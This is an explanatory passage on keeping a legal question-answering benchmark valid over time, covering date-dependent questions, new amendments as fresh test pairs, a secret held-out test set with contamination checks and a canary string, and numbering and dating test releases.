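Questions with a fixed date in the past rarely need a new answer. The tenant's email of 20 December 2024 will stay invalid unless a legislature or court changes the law retroactively. Answers to questions about "today" can go out of date, so a program should calculate them from the database on the day of the test.

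New amendments also supply new pairs of questions for testing, as they do for training. If an amendment was first announced after a model's training cutoff, the model cannot have memorised it, so the pair tests whether the system finds new law.

Published questions lose their value as a test once models have trained on them. Akarajaradwong and colleagues therefore keep their 500 test cases secret, publish 498 similar ones and hold 672 in reserve in case the secret set leaks. A model that did much better on the published cases would probably have seen them in training, but for the 13 models they compared on both sets, the scores differed by at most 0.16 points. The published files also contain a marker string that developers can use to filter them out of training data.

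The developer should give each release of the test a number and a date, and report both with every score. If the question about the press in Leeds says "today", a model that scored 100% in December 2026 should lose a point for repeating its answers in January 2027.
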